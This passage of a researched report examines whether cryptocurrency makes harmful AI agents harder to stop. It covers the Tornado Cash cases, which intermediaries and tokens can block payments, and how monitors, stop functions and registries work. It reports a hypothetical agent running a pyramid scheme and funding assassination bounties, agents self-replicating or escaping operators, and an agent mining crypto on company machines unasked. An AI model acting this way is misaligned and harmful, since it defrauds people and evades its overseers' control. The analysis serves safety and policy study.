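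The Treasury did not appeal. The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) reports that a Texas court ordered the sanctions reversed in January 2025 and that the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the Treasury presented the removal as discretionary in a case with "novel legal and policy issues". Because the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, other appeals courts could still decide differently.

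### Roman Storm's trial

The government had meanwhile brought criminal charges against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. Storm's trial began in New York in July 2025.

DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an account by a pro-developer advocacy group, sets out both sides' arguments. Prosecutors argued that the service had processed over $1 billion in criminal proceeds, that Storm and the other founders had made more than $12 million, and that they had kept running and promoting it after learning that criminals were using it. The defense replied that users kept control of their own money, that Storm couldn't stop anyone from using the pools, and that he had no agreement with any criminal.

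On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors used the part of the law that covers transmitting money the defendant knows to be criminal. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, arguing that failing to prevent a crime isn't the same as agreeing to assist it. His lawyers also cite a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox isn't responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the two open charges, which carry a combined maximum of 40 years. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge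 set the new trial for 26 April 2027 and had not yet decided on Storm's request.

The Block reports that Chainalysis, the tracing company that helped build the case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022, which is awkward for the prosecution.

### What the law can reach when code has no owner

The Tornado Cash pools still operate, and no court order can shut them down without the cooperation of the people who run Ethereum, but authorities can take legal action against almost everything around them.

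The government can punish people who run or build mixers. Storm's conviction doesn't depend on whether the pools are property, and the law is clearer still for someone who personally operates a mixer. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a bitcoin mixer. Sterlingov's defense disputed the evidence that tied him to the service rather than the legal status of code.

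Governments can also act against any part of a service that somebody controls. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, expects that the 2024 ruling will not protect the many DeFi projects whose members keep some control. An obvious example is a proxy whose administrator can replace its code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* says that developers who comply with legislation requiring their contracts to be "capable of upgrade or amendment" may bring them back within reach of sanctions, but developers who give up control can no longer repair flaws.

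A contract with no owner can still hold tokens that someone else controls. Circle could freeze the USDC at Tornado Cash's addresses because it controls USDC, but nobody could freeze the ether in the pools.

Congress could tighten the sanctions law, but the current administration has moved away from new restrictions. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal that would have imposed special requirements on financial institutions for transactions involving mixers. In the same announcement, it withdrew the 2020 proposal on self-custody wallets, which the Treasury had already marked as withdrawn in its regulatory agenda in 2024.

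### Companies between a program and the ledger

Most programs reach a blockchain through several companies. The table shows what each can do to a program that keeps its own private key.

| Company | What it can refuse | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeFi website | Use of its trading page | None if the program calls the contract directly |
| Node provider | Passing on transactions and answering queries | Delay until the program uses another provider |
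| Layer 2 operator | Including a transaction | Delay of up to about 12 hours on Base or 24 on Arbitrum, unless someone changes the rules |
| Block builder | Including a transaction in its blocks | Delay, usually of seconds or minutes |
| Stablecoin issuer | Any transfer of its token | Stops the payment until the issuer relents |

Uniswap's contracts accept trades from anyone, but the company that runs its main website screens visitors' wallet addresses and blocks some of them. The screening affects people much more than software, because an agent can write its own transactions instead of relying on the website's buttons.

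Running a node, a computer that follows the blockchain, takes a large disk and some maintenance, so most developers send their transactions through a node provider such as Infura or Alchemy. Both companies blocked requests to Tornado Cash in August 2022. Infura had also cut off wallet users in Venezuela that March, when it set a sanctions filter too broadly. If an agent's software has only one provider, such a failure leaves its money safe, but the agent can't spend it until somebody changes the software. Having a second provider in its settings would avoid most of the interruption.

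**Layer 2 operators.** Coinbase runs the computer that puts Base's transactions in order, so it can leave one out. The sender can then submit the transaction through a contract on Ethereum, which costs more gas, and Base's rules require the network to include it within 3,600 Ethereum blocks:

3,600 × 12 seconds = 12 hours

That is a real safeguard for savings but no help to an agent whose server bill is due in an hour.

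The people who can change a layer 2's contracts have more power than the operator. In April 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council, an elected group of 12, used its emergency powers to take about $70 million in stolen ether out of a thief's control, although the thief's key was still valid and had not authorized the transfer. Most observers welcomed the result, but it showed that ether on Arbitrum is easier to seize than ether on Ethereum itself.

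**Block builders.** Most Ethereum validators don't assemble their own blocks. They take ready-made ones from specialized builders, often through another intermediary called a relay, and builders and relays can both filter. If a share *c* of all blocks comes from companies that refuse a transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is

12 seconds / (1 − c)

In late November 2022, at the height of the Tornado Cash sanctions, relays that filtered sanctioned addresses handled about 79% of new Ethereum blocks. At that share, a transaction involving a sanctioned address would wait an average of 57 seconds, compared with 12 seconds without filtering. If the share were 99%, the average wait would be 20 minutes, and the transaction would have about a 5% chance of waiting more than an hour.

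These figures assume that the other validators accept a block containing the unwanted transaction. If validators with most of the locked-up ether agreed to reject such blocks, the transaction would never become final. Validators did not do this with Tornado Cash transactions.

### Which tokens are hardest to freeze

The list below ranks tokens from hardest to easiest to freeze. It covers only tokens in self-custody on Ethereum, because a company that holds the keys can block any token.

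| Rank | Token | Who can stop one holder from spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ether | Nobody acting alone |
| 2 | DAI | Nobody directly, but others can damage its backing |
| 3 | USDC | Circle, usually when the law requires it |
| 4 | USDT | Tether, often at the request of police |

Ether has no issuer and no contract with a list of blocked addresses. The people who run Ethereum could take ether from a holder without the holder's key only by agreeing to change the network's rules, as they did once, in 2016.

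DAI's token contract has no such list either, and nobody can replace its code. But USDC makes up part of its backing, and Circle could freeze the address that holds it. A freeze wouldn't stop anyone from sending DAI, but it could lower DAI's value. USDS, its successor, ranks lower because the holders of Sky's voting token can replace its code and could add a freeze function. LUSD is a dollar token with a stricter design, in which only ether backs the token and nobody can change the contracts.

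USDC and USDT are technically similar, and their ranking depends on how their issuers have behaved. That ranking could reverse, because the GENIUS rules would put more pressure on Circle than on a foreign issuer, and a few large cases could change the totals.

For theft victims, however, USDT is better to have held than ether, because there is a fair chance that Tether will freeze stolen USDT before the thief can swap it for ether. There is almost no chance of getting stolen ether frozen.

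An agent can't avoid freezes simply by choosing the token that is hardest to freeze, because sellers decide which tokens they accept, and nearly all x402 payments are in USDC. It could keep its savings in ether and swap a few dollars' worth into USDC at a time, so that a freeze would affect only the small USDC balance. It would then pay a trading fee on every swap and risk a fall in ether's price, which is far more likely than a freeze to cause a loss for an agent with ordinary customers and suppliers.

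## Whether these systems make harmful AI harder to stop

Anything that prevents an honest agent's savings from being frozen also protects the savings of an agent that defrauds people. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts therefore lets AI agents do kinds of harm that access to ordinary money does not. They base this argument on four properties of blockchains, which the table lists with their exceptions. Marino and Juels concede most of these exceptions.

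| Property | What it means | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government can halt a payment | Issuers freeze stablecoins, and exchanges block accounts |
| Immutability | Nobody can reverse a payment or delete a contract | Many contracts are upgradeable, and Ethereum once changed its rules to recover stolen money |
| Pseudonymity | Addresses carry no names | Payments are public, and exchanges know their customers |
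| Trustless exchange | A contract pays out without either side having to trust the other | The contract needs an oracle for anything outside the ledger |

They think the exceptions reduce the harm but don't prevent it, because an agent can learn to avoid the exchanges and tokens that have controls.

The rest of the argument concerns the agents. They make mistakes, and criminals can use them. They may also be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Because money helps with almost any goal, an agent might try to get it even if nobody asked it to.

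### A pyramid scheme run by an agent

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent deploys a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, in which new participants' money goes to earlier ones. If everyone has to recruit two people, each new layer of participants is larger than all the earlier layers together:

2ⁿ > 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

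So if recruitment stops after a full layer, more than half of the participants have paid and received nothing.

Marino and Juels sort the harm into three categories. "Autonomy" means that the agent is hard to stop and its actions are hard to undo. Nobody can remove the contract, and it keeps accepting money from new victims even if someone shuts the agent down. "Anonymity" means that it is hard to find out who is responsible. Investigators can see every payment, but they can't tell which agent wrote the contract or how many other agents are running similar schemes. "Automaticity" means that the agent can easily hire help, since a contract can guarantee payment to people who would never trust the agent. In the example, the agent bets its proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them.

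A case involving people rather than AI supports the point about autonomy. In August 2022, US regulators charged 11 people over Forsage, a pyramid scheme that had taken more than $300 million through smart contracts since January 2020. The Philippines and Montana had earlier ordered it to stop, but it continued. Forsage also needed a website and promoters to find victims, however, and the authorities could act against those. An AI agent could write the website and make the promotional videos itself, but it would still depend on companies to host them.

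A contract that pays for a crime automatically has a weak point, because it can't detect on its own whether the crime took place. Allen and colleagues describe how an AI model could act as the oracle and judge this from news reports. Their example is a bounty for tying a giant red balloon to the Washington Monument. The company that runs the model could refuse to answer, but a question about whether a newspaper mentions a red balloon looks harmless, so the model would also need access to the contract that will use the answer. Criminals could set up an oracle that skips such checks, but then everyone involved would have to trust it.

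### What a wallet doesn't give an agent

Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, who reject the common industry claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can "earn, spend, and 'survive'" on its own. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", which means that an agent acts on its own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", which means that others can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It automates payments, so no human has to approve each one, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off. Software can also make automated payments through ordinary finance. The advantage they do see in blockchains is neutrality, since blockchains treat an agent's transactions like anyone else's.

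This is a good answer to wallet sellers, but it only partly answers Marino and Juels. If the owner wants to stop an agent, the wallet hardly matters, apart from any contracts the agent has already deployed. It matters more if the owner is a criminal or can't be found. Police could contact a bank to block an agent's payment card, but if the agent holds a private key instead, they have to find its server, and the agent can use its money to rent another.

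An agent with $1,000 in ether could rent a $40-a-month server for 25 months. But most agents rely on a model that an AI company runs, and the company can close the account. An agent that runs a large open model itself needs far more expensive hardware. At $2 an hour, its $1,000 would last about three weeks. After that, it would have to earn or steal more to keep running.

The two works agree more than the survey's criticism suggests. The survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that someone might build to resist shutdown or that might escape their operators. It also accepts that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent harm. Both works recommend spending limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

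According to the survey, models at the time could not copy themselves onto outside computers. This conclusion was based on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks on which Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five models in 2025. The models completed many of the individual steps but had particular trouble with identity checks, which paying in crypto doesn't remove. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which AI agents spread to other machines in about 37% of attempts. An agent that can take over other people's computers doesn't need cryptocurrency to rent servers.

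### Truth Terminal and the people around it

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on X, is probably the best-known AI to have become rich in cryptocurrency. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its creator, Ayrey, built it on the open model Llama and trained it on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. People were involved at every step:

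| Time | What the bot did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Posted jokes and musings | Ayrey built the bot and released it on X |
| Summer 2024 | Chatted with the investor Marc Andreessen | Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin |
| October 2024 | Promoted a new token, GOAT | Someone else created GOAT, and others gave the bot tokens and bought their own |
| 21 October 2024 | Made a spelling mistake | Traders suspected a human author and sold |
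| Later | Kept posting | Ayrey managed its wallet and worked on a legal entity to hold its assets |

The Information reports that the bot began promoting GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. A writer at Blockworks suspects that Ayrey had nudged it toward Andreessen. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* estimates that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of all GOAT tokens, all of them gifts. IQ.wiki puts the bot's share at 1.93 million tokens, worth more than $832,000 at about 43 cents each. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that the price fell to 21 cents after the spelling mistake, which would have cut the holding's value to around $405,000.

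Cryptocurrency did make this easier. A stranger could create a token without permission, and anyone could send some of it to the bot. But the case shows little of the autonomy that Marino and Juels fear. According to the Daily Dot, Ayrey had the log-in for the bot's X account, watched its posts in real time and had deleted two of them. Ayrey also controlled the wallet, so the bot couldn't spend anything without him. The traders' reaction shows that they cared whether a human was writing the posts but had no way to check.

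Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment that tried to solve this by locking the password to an X account and the key to an Ethereum address inside protected hardware, so that only the AI could use them. The machine's owner can still unplug it, as with any wallet in such hardware.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent in training at Alibaba used company processors to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Firewall alerts led staff to the agent's logs, and they added examples of safe behavior to its training data. Nobody needed control over a blockchain to stop the agent, because people controlled the machines it ran on.

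### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy a market report for $50, and the agent agrees to pay $5,000. In most of the United States, the owner probably owes the money. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act recognizes contracts formed by electronic agents. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's agent. But if the owner's own agent made the mistake, the owner has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

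In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled that the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had broken its contract by reversing trades in which programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the trader who profited had exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer decides in advance what the agent will agree to.

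Operators can't easily blame the software for harm to other people, either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also argues that unpredictability is no excuse. The legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, and published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable. A California law in force since January 2026 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. In the pyramid example, the owner might escape a fraud charge, which requires intent, and still have to compensate the victims for negligence.

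A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. This includes defects that a system acquires by learning after its release. The directive covers injury, property damage and some lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would rarely help someone whose agent paid the wrong address. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

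In the United States, scholars have suggested that courts could also make developers give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could help define what courts expect of developers.

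A wallet provider that only supplies software has the strongest defense, because it doesn't control the payments. People who had bought scam tokens through Uniswap's contracts sued its developers, and in February 2025 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their federal securities claims. The court didn't think developers of a general-purpose contract should be responsible for other people's misuse of it. A provider that promises a $50 spending limit and then fails to enforce it would have a weaker defense.

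These rules are of little use to a victim who can't find anyone to sue. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal behind an agent remains a person or an institution. This is true of agents that businesses deploy openly, but if no human directs an agent's transactions, Allen and colleagues find it unclear whom the authorities could pursue.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to start with full liability for the agent's human sponsor and move gradually toward insurance and deposits that the agent itself locks up. A deposit would compensate victims without a lawsuit, but only up to its size. If the agent has locked up $1,000 and causes a loss of $20,000, the victims recover 5%, and someone still has to decide which claims are valid. *The Agent Economy* objects to sponsor liability because sponsors will control their agents tightly, but tight control is an advantage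 for stopping harmful agents.

### A legal shell for software

An agent may also benefit from legal protection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys market data under a contract and sues when the seller doesn't deliver. No court today would accept the agent itself as a party, but a court could accept a company or foundation that acts for the agent.

Ayrey is trying this with Truth Terminal by creating a nonprofit foundation to secure the bot's autonomy, according to dev.ua's *An AI bot from New Zealand became a crypto millionaire*. Asked about the bot's demand for rights, he says in Walker (2025), *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, "Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things." A foundation has human directors, so people would still make the legally binding decisions.

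A 2021 Wyoming law allows a company to leave its management to smart contracts, provided that someone can update them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a company with no human members. A person would set it up, write rules that bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Whether this works is disputed, and many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person.

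A shell company makes an AI agent easier to stop in some ways, because a court can send papers to a registered address and order the company to close. But it can also protect the people behind the agent. If the company owes victims $10,000 and has only $500, the victims normally can't collect the rest from its founder unless the founder was personally at fault or misused the company.

### Tests, stop functions and detection

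Marino and Juels want developers to test before release whether agents create scam contracts, hide payments in mixers or buy goods on illegal markets. They would also test agents that have no wallet, since these might learn to use a blockchain by themselves. They would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, which is too broad to be useful because almost any agent that can run code can create an address. Developers would learn more by testing whether an agent can earn money, pass a host's checks and keep running after someone shuts down its first server. A good result would still apply only to the tools the agent had in the test, and an owner can add others later.

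They also propose stop functions for contracts that agents deploy. In the pyramid example, a human with the right key could block new payments. A malicious agent would leave the function out, so something other than the agent has to require it. An owner could give the agent a smart account that can deploy only approved templates, each with a stop function. This would contain mistakes by an agent that uses its owner's wallet, but it would not restrain an agent that has created its own key. A thief could also steal the key to the stop function. Part of that problem is avoided if the contract stops taking money after 30 days unless a person renews it.

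Allen and colleagues suggest "circuit breakers" for the agent's account, which would suspend the agent's permissions if it suddenly spent much faster than usual. These can limit a loss in progress, but an agent that steals slowly might never trigger them.

Detecting agents on the ledger is harder. Mao and colleagues write that ERC-8004 lets contracts distinguish agents' transactions from humans' and apply different rules to each. But registration is voluntary, and a harmful agent has good reason not to register. Monitors would then have to infer from behavior which addresses belong to agents, and researchers who studied x402 payments had trouble telling real agents from scripts.

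False alarms are a serious problem when harmful agents are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million addresses belong to harmful agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others:

900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

Only about one flagged address in 12 would belong to a harmful agent. Freezing all of them would hurt nearly 10,000 innocent holders.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person, together with a way to revoke the agent's authority. They want organizations to deal only with registered agents. Agents would then have to show that they are registered, and sellers wouldn't have to work out which ones are harmful. But this rule would also shut out honest programs that have no owner, and it couldn't stop an agent from trading with people who ignore the registry.

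Many scams can be detected without knowing whether the author is an AI. A pyramid scheme, for example, has to pass new participants' money to earlier ones, and software can often recognize that pattern in a contract's code and payments. Wallets could then warn people before they pay in.
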